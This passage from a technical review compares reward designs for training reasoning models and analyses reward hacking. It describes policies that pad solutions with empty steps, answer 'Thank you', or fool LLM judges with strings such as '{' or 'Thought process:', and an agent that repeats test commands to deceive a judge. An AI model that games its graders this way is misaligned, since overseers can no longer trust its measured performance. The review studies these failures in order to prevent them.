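The Classic RM outputs a single number that indicates whether the response is correct, and learned from about 800,000 examples. The Chain-of-Thought RM writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, and learned from a similar number of examples that included such reasoning. In manual spot checks, the Classic RM was right about 84.4% of the time and the Chain-of-Thought RM 98.5%, so the team used the Chain-of-Thought RM in training. The team did not say how many verdicts it checked or how it chose them.

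The difference in accuracy matters more in training than it may appear. Suppose a policy gives 16 wrong answers to a hard question, and each checker makes mistakes independently and as often on wrong answers as on right ones. A checker with 84.4% accuracy would accept at least one wrong answer in 93% of such groups, and one with 98.5% accuracy would in 21%. If the checker accepts exactly one, that answer's reward minus the group average is 1 − 1/16 ≈ +0.94, compared with about −0.06 for the others, so the update strongly reinforces a wrong answer. Real mistakes are unlikely to be independent, since a checker that accepts a wrong answer once will probably accept similar ones again.

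Later work supports the decision to use a learned checker for answers that are hard to verify. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) compares policies trained with a rule as the checker to policies trained with a model as the checker, and reports that a strong model matters most for such answers.

The Kimi team therefore used a generative reward model in the reward for mathematics, while DeepSeek's R1-Zero used none for such tasks. Both approaches depend on a reference answer. DeepSeek later described a language model given a reference answer as robust against reward hacking, so the two teams disagreed less than their training methods suggest.

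### Reasons in six other reports

Two of the other reports came out before R1. *Tulu 3* (2024), from the Allen Institute for AI, introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for training in which a correctness check replaces the reward model. *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) described mathematics models from Alibaba's Qwen team. The other four, all from 2025, are the reports by Mistral and by Hu and colleagues, *DAPO* from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, and *QwQ-32B*, Qwen's announcement of a reasoning model. The table compares the rewards in all six reports with Kimi's.

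| Report | Reward for mathematics or code | Stated reason | Comparison offered in support |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DAPO* | +1 for a matching answer, −1 otherwise, with a length penalty | Reward models usually suffer from hacking | None; cites six earlier works |
| Hu and colleagues | 1 for a matching answer, 0 otherwise | Complicated rewards are unnecessary and may allow hacking | Preliminary experiments, results not shown |
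| *Tulu 3* | 10 for a correct response, 0 otherwise | Simplicity; learned scores add noise | Rule alone against rule plus learned score |
| *Magistral* | Rules for format, correctness and length, plus a language bonus | None for avoiding learned rewards | Passing all tests against the share of tests passed |
| Qwen, QwQ-32B | Answer check for mathematics, execution for code | To ensure that final solutions are correct | None |
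| Yang and colleagues | Answer match plus a learned score | Feedback beyond the final answer | None |
| *Kimi k1.5* | Tests for code, learned checker for free-form answers | Equal answers can look different | Spot checks of two learned checkers |

#### Teams that named hacking

*DAPO* makes the statement closest to DeepSeek's. In one sentence with six citations, it says that the use of a reward model "usually suffers from the reward hacking problem", and then it introduces its rule-based reward. The team tested five successive changes to its training method, which together raised the AIME score from 30 to 50. Two of them changed how training treats overlong responses, but none replaced the rule with a learned reward.

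Like the Kimi team, the DAPO team had difficulty with equivalent answers, and they solved it by changing the questions. If an answer had the form (a + √b)/c, a language model rewrote the question to ask for a + b + c, an integer that a simple program can check. This avoids using a learned checker during training, but some wrong answers still pass. For example, the correct answer (1 + √5)/2 gives a sum of 8, but a policy that wrongly arrives at (2 + √3)/3 also gets 8.

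Hu and colleagues wrote that their preliminary experiments had shown complicated reward functions to be unnecessary and a possible source of hacking. This remark follows a comparison with R1-Zero, whose format reward they had dropped, so "complicated" may well refer to extra rules and not to learned models. Their published curve shows the policy quickly learning the right format from the answer reward alone. This is good evidence that a format reward is unnecessary, but it doesn't show hacking. Their claim that a minimal reward "leaves no room" for hacking is too strong, because a policy can still be rewarded for a lucky guess.

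The DAPO team, Hu and colleagues, and Mistral all trained without a KL penalty. The DAPO team argued that training for long reasoning moves the policy far from its starting point anyway. *Magistral* adds that a reference model takes extra computation, and Hu and colleagues measured better benchmark scores without the penalty. None of them tied this choice to rule-based rewards. Still, without the penalty, a learned reward model would have been easier to exploit in these runs.

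#### Teams that gave another reason or none

Among these reports, only *Tulu 3* directly compares training with and without a learned reward. The team trained policies on GSM8K with the rule alone and with a reward model's score added, using six strengths of KL penalty for each. The rule alone gave better results on GSM8K. Adding the learned score made results noisier, especially the average over all benchmarks, and the team advised, "Do Not Use the Scores from RM."

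A noisy score misleads the update in scattered directions, while hacking pushes it consistently towards exploiting a flaw in the score. The experiment also used a general reward model trained on UltraFeedback, a dataset of preferences between responses. The result is a good reason not to add a general preference score to a working answer check, but like DeepSeek's Codeforces curve, it provides little evidence about a reward model built to judge correctness.

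In the same experiments, the policies' average score across benchmarks usually fell as they moved further from their starting point, which the team called overoptimisation. This happened with the rule as the only reward, so the policies lost ability without a learned reward to exploit, as in DeepSeek's language-consistency experiment.

The team found its reward model useful for initializing PPO's value network, which predicts reward, even where it advised against using the model as the reward. Starting the value network from the reward model's weights gave the best GSM8K score and higher average scores than starting from the policy's weights.

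Mistral said its method followed the recipe that DeepSeek had made known. In *Magistral*, a response in the wrong format gets 0, and one in the right format gets 0.1, plus another 0.9 if the answer is correct. A response that keeps to the user's language gets a further 0.1. A small trained classifier identifies the language, so the reward depends partly on a learned model, though the classifier doesn't judge the reasoning.

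Mistral compared two rule-based rewards for code. Its normal reward required a program to pass every test, while the alternative was proportional to the share of tests passed. In a 250-step trial with a 24-billion-parameter model, the proportional reward produced useful differences between rollouts more often and discarded a third as much data. But the policy did 2% worse on LiveCodeBench, and its responses grew more slowly. The team suspected that partial credit gives a false signal in favour of wrong programs. DeepSeek had claimed in 2024 that finer feedback was one advantage of learned scores, but in this trial it did not help even when it came from a rule.

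Qwen wrote in its QwQ-32B announcement that it used an accuracy check and code execution "rather than relying on traditional reward models", but did not mention reward hacking. According to *Compact Reasoning*, an account of the model by the education company deeplearning.ai, Qwen used these rewards in the first of two training stages and gave no partial credit for intermediate steps.

#### A team that kept a learned score

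Six months earlier, Qwen had combined a rule with a learned score. Yang and colleagues wanted feedback on the reasoning as well as the final answer. They trained a reward model on 618,000 problems with six responses each, labelled by whether the final answer was correct. The finer feedback therefore depended on the model learning something about good reasoning from final answers alone, as the one built by Uesato and colleagues had done. The combined reward is

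r = σ(0.5 × r_m) + (r_v − 1)

where r_m is the learned score, r_v is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A wrong answer that the reward model loves, with r_m = 4, gets 0.88 − 1 = −0.12. A correct answer that it dislikes, with r_m = −4, gets 0.12. However high the learned score, a wrong answer can't overtake a correct one.

This limits hacking only when a group contains both correct and wrong answers. If every rollout is correct, the learned score alone decides which ones the update reinforces. Suppose half of them score 0.90 and half 0.80. GRPO subtracts the mean, 0.85, and divides by the standard deviation, 0.05, so the advantages become +1 and −1. A plain 0-or-1 reward gives the same advantages when half the rollouts are correct and half are wrong. A small difference in the learned score, perhaps due to longer working, can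 therefore affect the update as much as correctness does.

Yang and colleagues reduced this problem at the start by choosing questions that earlier models had answered correctly in two to five of eight attempts. But as a policy improves, more of its groups become entirely correct. The *DAPO* team saw the number of such groups keep rising, and replaced them with fresh questions because they had no effect on its policy when the reward came only from a rule. In Qwen's setup, these groups would still have changed the policy, based only on the learned score. Yang and colleagues published good results for the finished models but no run with the rule alone, so it isn't clear whether the learned score helped or hurt.

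### Measurement, citation and convention

Two of the seven reports give reward hacking as a reason for choosing a simple rule. One relies on citations and the other on unpublished preliminary experiments. The Kimi team also based its claim about guessable questions on its own observations, but it didn't report how many questions were hackable or how much the filter improved the policy.

No team supported its choice with a run in which a learned reward for mathematics or code rose while the policy got worse at the task. *Tulu 3* instead shows that adding a general preference score to a rule worked poorly, *Magistral* compares two rules, and *Kimi k1.5* compares the accuracy of two learned checkers before any policy is trained against them.

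Agreement among these teams is therefore weak evidence that they had all seen learned rewards fail. Several were trying to reproduce or extend R1, and a team that copies a successful method has little reason to test the alternative its inventors rejected. By 2026, papers often adopted rule-based rewards without arguing for them. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) uses a 0-or-1 reward "following common practice" and cites DeepSeek. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the absence of reward model error as the key advantage of verifiable rewards, since a policy can't hack a reward model if there isn't one. That is true by definition, but it doesn't show how well a learned reward would have done on the same problems.

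## How do process reward models get hacked during training?

A policy can hack a process reward model by writing far more steps than it needs or by writing almost nothing, depending on how the training method combines the step scores. Academic teams have published runs in which the process reward rose while accuracy on mathematics collapsed. DeepSeek's account of R1 includes no evidence of this kind. In one 2026 experiment, though, two policies finished training on process rewards alone with no sign of hacking.

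### Why adding up the scores rewards extra steps

Reinforcement learning usually credits each step with its own reward and all the rewards that come after it, as *DeepSeekMath* did. If a PRM gives the n steps of a response the scores r₁ to rₙ, the return of step t is

Gₜ = rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + … + rₙ

This sum depends on the number of steps as well as their quality. Suppose one response solves a problem in three sound steps that each score 0.9, while another consists of thirty empty steps, such as "Let us consider the problem carefully", that each score 0.6. The sums are 3 × 0.9 = 2.7 and 30 × 0.6 = 18, so the update favours the empty response even though the PRM rated every one of its steps lower. Taking the minimum step score instead gives 0.9 and 0.6, which ranks the sound response higher.

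A more accurate PRM wouldn't solve this problem, because a useless step like "12 = 12" is still correct. At 1 point per correct step, a perfect scorer would give thirty such steps a total of 30 and the three-step solution a total of 3. The incentive would be the same if a fixed program, rather than a neural network, checked every line.

Averaging removes the direct reward for length, but filler steps can still hide a mistake. In the invented scores for Maya's change, Response C has a correct step scored 0.99 and a mistaken one scored 0.04, so its average is 0.515. Ten filler steps at 0.9 would raise the average to 0.84, but the minimum would stay at 0.04.

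### Empty steps in a 2024 experiment

Gao, Xu and colleagues documented this exploit before R1 appeared, in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024). They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model with PPO, using a rule-based answer check as the main reward and adding scores from an outcome reward model or a PRM.

To label steps without human annotators, the team had a model continue each partial solution eight times and counted the latest step as correct if any continuation reached the right answer. This test is lenient because even an empty step passes if the model can still solve the problem afterwards.

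The table shows accuracy on the MATH test set. The team reported early results for the two rewards whose policies later deteriorated.

| Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before training | 24.90% |
| Answer check alone | 30.58% |
| Answer check + outcome reward model | 30.57% |
| Answer check + PRM | 11.16% after one pass through the data |
| Answer check + normalised PRM | 29.66% after two passes, 12.36% after five |
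| Answer check + PRM with Clip | 30.30% |
| Answer check + PRM with Delta | 30.68% |
| Answer check + PRM with Clip and Delta | 31.44% |

When trained on the raw PRM scores, the policy wrote more and more short steps, and eventually steps of a single word or an emoji. When asked for the tenth term of a sequence, it began with steps such as "Establish formula", which scored 0.96 although it contained no formula. Later steps such as "nothing" scored 0.13 but still added to the total, which reached 146.42, compared with 5 for a correct answer.

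The normalised version rescales the scores around the group's mean, as *DeepSeekMath* did. In the example of three sound steps and thirty empty ones, the mean is about 0.63, so each empty step earns a negative reward and padding no longer raises the total. But a policy can still increase its reward by repeating any step that scores above the mean. That may be why the normalised reward worked for two passes and then failed. DeepSeek may have had good results with step scores in 2024 because its short rollouts left little room for repetition.

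Gao and colleagues proposed two fixes. Clip subtracts a threshold η from each score and sets anything positive to zero:

r′ = min(r − η, 0)

With η = 0.8, the three sound steps earn 0 and the thirty empty ones lose 0.2 each, for a total of −6. Extra steps can no longer raise the reward.

Delta gives each step its own score minus the score of the next step. When the return adds these differences up, the intermediate scores cancel:

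(r₁ − r₂) + (r₂ − r₃) + r₃ = r₁

Each step's return therefore contains only its own score and the reward for the final answer. The last step gets no process score because the answer check already covers it. The team also tested a fixed penalty per step and a length correction on artificial solutions, but both could still favour repetition over a correct solution.

Clip and Delta together beat the answer check alone by less than one percentage point in this test. In further experiments with six models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, the combination helped on nearly every measure. But every run included the answer check, so these results don't show whether a PRM can replace it.

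### Taking the minimum

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) tested that directly in *Stop Summation*. They trained a seven-billion-parameter PRM on PRM800K, a dataset of human judgements of solution steps. It was slightly better at finding the first error in a solution than the earlier PRMs they compared it with. They then trained three policies, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, on about 8,000 competition problems. They trained each policy separately with the PRM alone, with a rule-based answer check alone, and with both. When they used both, the PRM scored every problem, but only 800 problems had reference answers.

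Summing the step scores caused Qwen2.5-Math-7B's training to collapse at step 25, both with the PRM alone and with the mixture. By step 80, the policies averaged about 30% on five mathematics benchmarks, down from 39.5% before training.

One of the team's examples shows this happening even without padding. The policy wrote an incorrect nine-step solution to a problem about rotating a complex number. The first three steps only planned the solution, and the PRM scored them 0.97, 0.75 and 0.99. It gave negative scores to four of the six calculation steps. Summing the scores from each step onwards gives returns of +2.54, +1.57 and +0.82 for the planning steps, and a negative return for every calculation step. The update therefore trains the policy to plan more and calculate less.

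The team replaced the sum with an approximation of the minimum. It multiplies each score by a weight that is larger for lower scores:

rᵢ* = rᵢ × exp(−rᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(−rⱼ/T)

The team set T to 0.1, which puts most of the weight on the worst step. When all the scores are equal, each step gets equal weight. Thirty steps at 0.6 therefore get 0.02 each, or 0.6 in total, and three steps at 0.9 get 0.3 each, or 0.9 in total. The existing training code can still sum the transformed scores. For the complex-number solution, the transformed scores give every step a negative return, with the largest penalty on the first incorrect step.

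With this change, training with the PRM alone brought Qwen2.5-Math-7B to an average of 49.3%, slightly above the 48.3% from the answer check alone. It also matched the answer check's accuracy on MATH-500, a subset of MATH, in about 30% as many training steps. A learned reward that used no reference answers during policy training could therefore match a rule-based one, at least for a few hundred steps.

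The mixture produced the best policy, which averaged 53.3% across five benchmarks. It scored 82.5% on AMC23, a set of 40 contest questions, while the policies trained with the other two rewards scored 60%. That difference of nine questions accounts for nearly all of the mixture's lead. On the other four benchmarks, the mixture averaged 46.0% and the others about 45.3%. The mixture also beat the answer check on the other two base models, by 3.8 and 2.7 points. But the team reported the best saved checkpoint from each run, so the results don't show whether any run later collapsed.

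Training with the PRM alone did collapse this way around step 270, when the process reward rose while the share of correct answers fell sharply. This is much stronger evidence of reward hacking than DeepSeek's Codeforces curve, because the learned reward and the independent check both measured performance on the same mathematics problems. The team saw hacking in every run that used the PRM alone, and concluded that a better combining rule could only delay it.

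### What the hacked policies wrote

Cheng and colleagues describe three forms of hacking. In one, the policy plans without solving the problem. When asked to evaluate a sum of three trigonometric terms, it wrote seven steps with headings, each explaining which identity might help, but never calculated a value.

In another hack, the policy writes its whole response as one step. The training code treats a double line break as the end of a step, and the team had tried a baseline that penalised responses with more steps when process rewards were equal. The policy learned to leave out the double line breaks, so the PRM had to judge an entire solution at once. Computing the baseline per token instead of per step removed this incentive.

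The most common form under the PRM alone was a response with no mathematics in it, such as "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or an empty string. The PRM scores each step from only the question and the text so far, so its score for a polite opening doesn't reflect that nothing follows, and the opening itself contains no mistake. The team considers this failure unavoidable with PRMs of this design, but using the minimum step score as the return probably makes it more attractive. Adding a step with a positive score would raise a sum, but no added step can raise a minimum, so the safest response is a short one containing nothing that the PRM would score low.

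An answer check gives "Thank you" a reward of 0, which helps explain why reference answers for a tenth of the problems kept the mixture stable. But when the team doubled the weight of the process rewards, Qwen2.5-7B began to produce long, repetitive responses that the answer check accepted, and training collapsed within five updates. Giving a reward of 0 to responses in which a program detected repetition didn't help much, because the policy began to repeat itself in different words.

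### Updating the process model during training

A team could also retrain the PRM as the policy changes, but if the PRM needs human step labels, the team would have to collect new ones throughout training. *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) introduces PRIME, which avoids the need for step labels by deriving a score for every token from a model trained only on checks of final answers.

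The score compares two language models, a reward model π_φ and a fixed reference model:

rₜ = β × log( π_φ(yₜ | earlier text) / π_ref(yₜ | earlier text) )

Here yₜ is token t and β is 0.05. If the reward model gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the reference model gives it 0.3, the token's score is 0.05 × ln 2 ≈ +0.035. If the probabilities are reversed, the score is −0.035. Training adjusts the reward model so that these scores sum to a high total for correct responses and a low one for wrong responses. The two models start out identical, so every token's score is 0 at first.

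In each round, the policy writes four responses to each of 256 questions. A rule-based check marks the answers, and those marks update the reward model. The policy then trains on the reward model's token scores plus the result of the check. The marks take no extra resources to produce because the policy's training already uses them. This weakens DeepSeek's objection to the resources needed for retraining, though not to those needed for running a second network.

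To test whether updating the reward model mattered, Cui and colleagues measured how often it ranked a correct response above a wrong one. A version trained in advance and then frozen began with high accuracy but got worse as the policy changed, while the versions that kept learning improved. The team also found that starting the reward model as a copy of the policy worked better than first training it on 500,000 additional examples. They suggested that a reward model trained only on the policy's own responses suffers less from drift.

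After 240 steps, PRIME averaged 41.0% on seven mathematics and programming benchmarks, compared with 36.9% for training on the answer check alone. PRIME reached 43.9% after 592 steps, but the comparison run stopped at 240, so it isn't clear whether it would have caught up. Cheng and colleagues tested PRIME's finished model on their five benchmarks, where it scored 48.9%, close to the 48.3% scored by their own policy, which they trained from the same base model using answer checks. The comparison is rough because the two policies had different training data.

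PRIME still sums its token scores and always adds the answer check, so its success doesn't show that an updated process model could be the only reward, or that the method would work on tasks with no checkable answer. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) also points to a mismatch in this kind of model, which is trained on the total for a whole response but then used to score parts of it. The total can be right even if the wrong tokens get the credit.

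### A different scorer under the same rule

*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment of Cheng and colleagues with two new PRMs. Both started from the same 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and used the solutions in PRM800K. One learned from the human step labels, while the other, uPRM, used neither those labels nor reference answers.

To train uPRM, the researchers inserted "correct" and "incorrect" marks after the steps of a solution and measured the probability a language model assigned to each possible position of the first mistake. Judging several solutions together made these estimates more reliable. uPRM then learned to choose the positions with the highest probabilities.

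Under the minimum rule, the PRM with human labels caused training to collapse in fewer than 50 steps on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and after several hundred on the 1.5-billion-parameter version. Training with uPRM finished on both models, and the team saw no sign of hacking. Across three benchmarks, the larger model averaged 54.3% with uPRM, compared with 52.6% with the answer check. The smaller model averaged 47.3% with uPRM, compared with 43.2% with the answer check. On Qwen2.5-7B, however, both PRMs led to hacking before training ended.

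Adding reference answers for a tenth of the problems may not be a general remedy either. Even with them, the PRM with human labels led to hacking in at least one run on each of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B.

uPRM did not survive because it was better at finding mistakes. On ProcessBench, a test of locating the first error, it averaged about 48, compared with 57.5 for the PRM of Cheng and colleagues. Gadetsky and colleagues could not fully explain its robustness. Their result supports the argument in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) that researchers should judge a PRM by what happens to a policy trained with it.

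Other work from 2026 shows how much a PRM can miss even before a policy starts to exploit it. In *Causal Reward Adjustment*, Song, Song and colleagues (2026) describe a PRM that gave a score of 0.973 to a step requiring x to be both at least 5 and at most −5. They used the PRM to choose between partial solutions during a search, without training the policy. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) tested two PRMs and found that harmless changes of wording reliably had little effect on either, but that they missed different errors in logic. Qwen's PRM failed to penalise solutions that belonged to a different question, while Skywork's caught these better but was worse at detecting invented reasoning. A policy could therefore learn a different exploit from each.

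### Process rewards for agents

Some training methods for agents, which are language models that act through tools over many turns, don't add up step scores. In *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025), for example, the PRM ranks two possible responses from the policy, and training favours the higher-ranked one. With a PRM trained on 10,000 rollouts, the process reward kept rising on validation data while the success rate peaked and then fell. The paper suggests that the PRM may have had too little training data and that the policy may have moved too far from it.

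Wang, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Lean4AgenticRL*, use process rewards but limit them tightly. They divide an agent's work on a programming or command-line task into stages and give each step the reward

r = α + c × β

where α is +1 if the whole task succeeds and −1 if it fails, and β is +1 or −1 depending on whether the stage met its goal. The factor c is 0.5 in successful rollouts and 0.2 in failed ones. A step in a failed rollout can therefore earn at most −0.8, while one in a successful rollout earns at least +0.5 before penalties. The method also averages over the steps in a stage, so extra steps don't add reward.

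Programs check the stage goals where they can, and a language model judges the rest. The team warned that a policy could fool this judge by running the same test command several times to simulate repeated repairs. It therefore added rule-based penalties for repetition and empty commands. These penalties can only lower a reward, so the policy can't gain reward from them. The team also uses the stage rewards only when every rollout in a group fails or at least 75% succeed, because the final result gives a less stable signal in those groups.

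The resulting 27-billion-parameter model scored 77.3% on TerminalBench-2.1, a test of command-line tasks. The team's two models beat their base models by an average of 9.89 percentage points across three benchmarks, though that gain includes the effect of rewarding the final result. The method is good evidence that process rewards can usefully supplement outcome rewards, but it gives the learned judge little power to override the outcome.

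### Is hacking inevitable?

Cheng and colleagues kept the same PRM and changed only how they combined its scores, which delayed the collapse from step 25 to about step 270. Summing the scores was therefore the main cause of the early collapse. Errors in the learned scores caused the later one, when the PRM gave high scores to responses like "Thank you". Such errors also caused the agent training on ranked pairs to get worse.

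A fixed scorer gives the policy time to find such errors, and PRIME's measurements show that the scorer's accuracy can also decline as the policy changes. But uPRM was fixed too, and two policies trained against it without visible hacking. Keeping the scorer fixed is a risk, and how soon it leads to failure depends on the scorer's errors and on the policy.

DeepSeek's claim that a learned PRM "inevitably leads to reward hacking" is therefore too strong in general. It is more plausible for a fixed PRM that supplies the only reward in a long run. The published experiments were much smaller than DeepSeek's. Cheng and colleagues trained policies of up to 7 billion parameters for 500 or 1,000 steps, with at most 8,192 tokens per response. Each step used 512 responses, so the PRM-only run on Qwen2.5-Math-7B had produced only about 138,000 responses when hacking began. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter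 run allowed four times as many tokens per response, and R1's second stage of reinforcement learning alone lasted 1,700 steps.

Longer runs and longer responses give a policy more chances to find an exploit, so uPRM's clean runs don't show that it would resist hacking under DeepSeek's conditions. A stronger KL penalty may not prevent hacking either. Gao and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.1, a hundred times the value in DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter run, and their policy still learned to write empty steps. But DeepSeek could have trained a much larger PRM than any of these teams did, and a larger PRM might have been harder to exploit.

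DeepSeek hasn't said how it combined the step scores in its R1 experiments. If it summed them, as it did in *DeepSeekMath*, a policy could have hacked the reward even if the PRM judged every step correctly.

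## Are learned answer checkers safe to train against?

Learned answer checkers aren't always safe to train against, even though comparing a response with a reference answer seems easy for a language model. In several published runs, policies learned to earn full reward with a single bracket or the words "Thought process:". Other policies trained for hundreds of steps against similar checkers with no visible hacking, and the checkers' accuracy on ordinary responses doesn't explain the difference.

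### Correct answers that rules reject

Teams want learned checkers because rules reject correct answers written in an unexpected form, such as 45° instead of π/4. This is called a false negative, and accepting a wrong answer is called a false positive.

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, measured how often rule-based checkers accept wrong answers and how often they reject correct ones. They took 1,000 questions from each of four mathematical training sets, sampled two responses to each question, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o mark the responses against the reference answers. On a sample of 1,000 responses, GPT-4o's marks agreed closely with those of human annotators. The researchers then ran three popular rule-based checkers on the responses from a strong reasoning model. About 99% or more of the answers the checkers accepted were correct. But the simplest checker,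 which mostly compares strings, rejected 8% to 22% of the correct answers, depending on the dataset, and the other two rejected 5% to 14%.

The rules rejected more of the correct answers from stronger models, which can solve problems with more complicated answers. The rules also did much worse outside mathematics, rejecting between 42% and 65% of the correct answers to general science questions.

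### Training with a rule and a model

Huang and colleagues kept the rule and added a learned checker. If the rule accepts an answer, the policy gets its reward at once. Otherwise, the checker compares the answer with the reference and can overturn the rejection. The team trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on DeepScaleR, a set of mathematics problems, without a KL penalty.

In the table, precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct, and recall is the share of correct answers the checker accepts. Both cover only responses the rule had rejected. The attack rate is how often the checker accepted 13 kinds of empty or misleading answers the team wrote to test it. The last score is the policy's average on six mathematics benchmarks at each run's best checkpoint.

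| Learned checker behind the rule | Precision | Recall | Attack rate | Policy's score | Hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 55.0% | No |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0.68 | 0.49 | 12.3% | 57.3% | No |
| The same model, fine-tuned as a checker | 0.73 | 0.62 | 18.8% | 55.6% | Yes |
| general-verifier | 0.90 | 0.86 | 7.7% | 57.0% | No |
| xVerify-3B | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.4% | No average given | No |

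The small model without fine-tuning raised the score by 2.3 points and added 25.7% to the training time. The team then fine-tuned this model on about 20,000 examples of checking, which made it more accurate. Training against it looked normal for about 450 steps. Then the reward jumped while the share of answers that GPT-4o marked correct fell steeply, and training collapsed. The 55.6% in the table comes from the best checkpoint, so it does not reflect the collapse.

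Most of the hacked answers were either a single character, such as "{", or a long string of random characters. In one example, the reference answer was 0.3 and the policy's whole answer was an opening bracket. In its written reasoning, the checker treated the bracket as the set {0.3}, although the policy had never written 0.3. It then equated the one-element set with its element and concluded that the answers matched.

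The same fine-tuned checker led to hacking on two other training sets. On Skywork-OR1, another math dataset, the reward diverged from GPT-4o's marks at step 400, and the policy scored 55.5%, compared with 58.7% for training with the rule alone. On general science questions, the two diverged after about 200 steps. That policy scored 35.9% on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, slightly worse than before training. Training with the rule alone reached 41.4%, and training with the rule and general-verifier reached 45.0%. A learned checker can therefore be well worth using when the policy doesn't hack it.

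### Why a more accurate checker can be worse

Models rarely answer "{" when solving a problem, so a checker could accept every such answer and still be almost as accurate on a fixed test set. Training against that checker then rewards these answers and makes them common. The checker's fine-tuning examples probably didn't teach it to reject them, because the solutions came from a capable 32-billion-parameter model and would have contained little nonsense.

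The attack tests of Huang and colleagues only partly fit this explanation. Fine-tuning raised the checker's acceptance of empty symbols from 23.6% to 29.5% but lowered its acceptance of gibberish from 20.8% to 10.6%. Yet the policy exploited gibberish only against the fine-tuned checker. The team suggests that its policies weren't strong enough to exploit the original checker. It is hard to see why they would be too weak, since a policy trained from the same base model found both exploits against the fine-tuned checker.

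The prompts may explain some of the difference. The original checker's prompt contained the two answers but not the question, along with an instruction to reject nonsense such as a random string. The prompt for the fine-tuned checkers added the question and lacked that instruction, so the experiment changed both the prompt and the checker's training. The prompt can't be the whole cause, though, because the team gave general-verifier the question too and saw no hacking in its run.

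xVerify-3B gives a verdict without writing any reasoning first. Over 550 steps, its reward stayed within 0.004 of the reward based on GPT-4o's marks. The team recommends this kind of checker, arguing that written reasoning gives a misleading answer more opportunity to steer the verdict. That may be right, but one run of 550 steps is thin evidence. The fine-tuned checker would also have looked safe if the team had stopped at step 400.

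### The judge that accepted "Thought process:"

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found a similar weakness when one of their training runs collapsed. They were training Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions and used the much larger Qwen2.5-72B as a judge to compare each response with the reference answer. The responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. When the team tested the trained model on 5,000 other questions, 94.26% of its responses contained only "Thought Process:", and the judge marked about 90% of all its responses correct.

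The team then gave a range of judges ten responses that contained no answer, such as a blank space, a colon and the word "Solution" in several languages, using questions from five datasets. The table shows the judges' false-positive rates on these responses alongside their accuracy on VerifyBench, Yan and colleagues' test of judges on ordinary responses.

| Judge | Average false-positive rate | Worst case | Accuracy on VerifyBench |
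|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 92.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 94.3% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 94.2% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% | 95.0% |
| general-verifier | 9.7% | 87.0% | 67.7% |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | 95.7% |
| Master-RM-7B (the team's repair) | 0.1% | 2.9% | 94.5% |

Qwen2.5-72B and Master-RM-7B are about equally accurate on ordinary responses, but one accepts two-thirds of the empty ones and the other almost none.

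Zhao and colleagues suspect that large judges solve the question themselves and then compare the reference answer with their own solution, ignoring the response. Removing the question from the prompt cut Qwen2.5-72B's average false-positive rate from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K and from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH, which supports this explanation. The rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1% on a set of general reasoning questions, where a judge may also need the question to tell whether two answers are equivalent. Huang and colleagues left the question out, which may explain why they found Qwen2.5-72B almost immune to empty symbols.

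To repair the weakness, the team had GPT-4o-mini write 20,000 solutions and kept only the first sentence of each. These sentences typically describe what the solution will do but contain none of the work. The team labelled them all wrong, added them to 160,000 ordinary examples and fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter checker on the result. None of the ten test responses appeared in the added data, so the checker had learned something more general than a list of banned phrases. But the team did not report training a policy against the checker, and a policy might still find a weakness that the ten responses don't cover.

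Li, Wu and Liu (2025), in *AdvJudge-Zero*, automated the search for such responses and pushed false-positive rates above 90% for 22 of 24 judge-dataset pairings, although the rates were much lower when they added the text to the end of a response. They also fine-tuned the judge on the text they had found and tested it in training. According to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, five of ten GRPO runs on MATH collapsed against the original judge, mostly into empty responses and within about 170 steps. None of these collapses occurred with the fine-tuned judge. A new search still found text that the fine-tuned judges accepted about 9% to 31% of the time.

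The ten runs differed only in their random seed, so chance affects whether a policy finds an exploit. This makes the single runs of Huang and colleagues harder to interpret. Their original checker may have been safer than the fine-tuned one, or the policy trained against it may have missed an exploit by chance.

The problem also occurs outside question answering. *Gaia2* (2026), which presents a benchmark for agents, describes an agent trained against a checker that included a language model. The agent learned to put increasingly complex code into the text it submitted, which led the checker's model to accept failed attempts. Adding a check on style stopped this exploit.

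### ByteDance's two checkers

ByteDance's *DAPO* team avoided learned checkers by rewriting questions to have integer answers. In *Seed1.5-Thinking* (2025), another ByteDance team also preferred integer answers but used learned checkers for mathematics and science. Seed-Verifier receives the question, the reference answer and the policy's answer, and returns only "YES" or "NO". Seed-Thinking-Verifier reasons at length before giving its verdict. The team trained it by reinforcement learning alongside mathematics problems, grading each verdict as right or wrong.

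On 456 human-labelled examples, Seed-Verifier was right 82.7% of the time and Seed-Thinking-Verifier 99.3%. These figures resemble those for Kimi's two reward models, but the Seed team chose the examples from cases that Seed-Verifier couldn't handle consistently. Both checkers were more than 98% accurate on their training examples.

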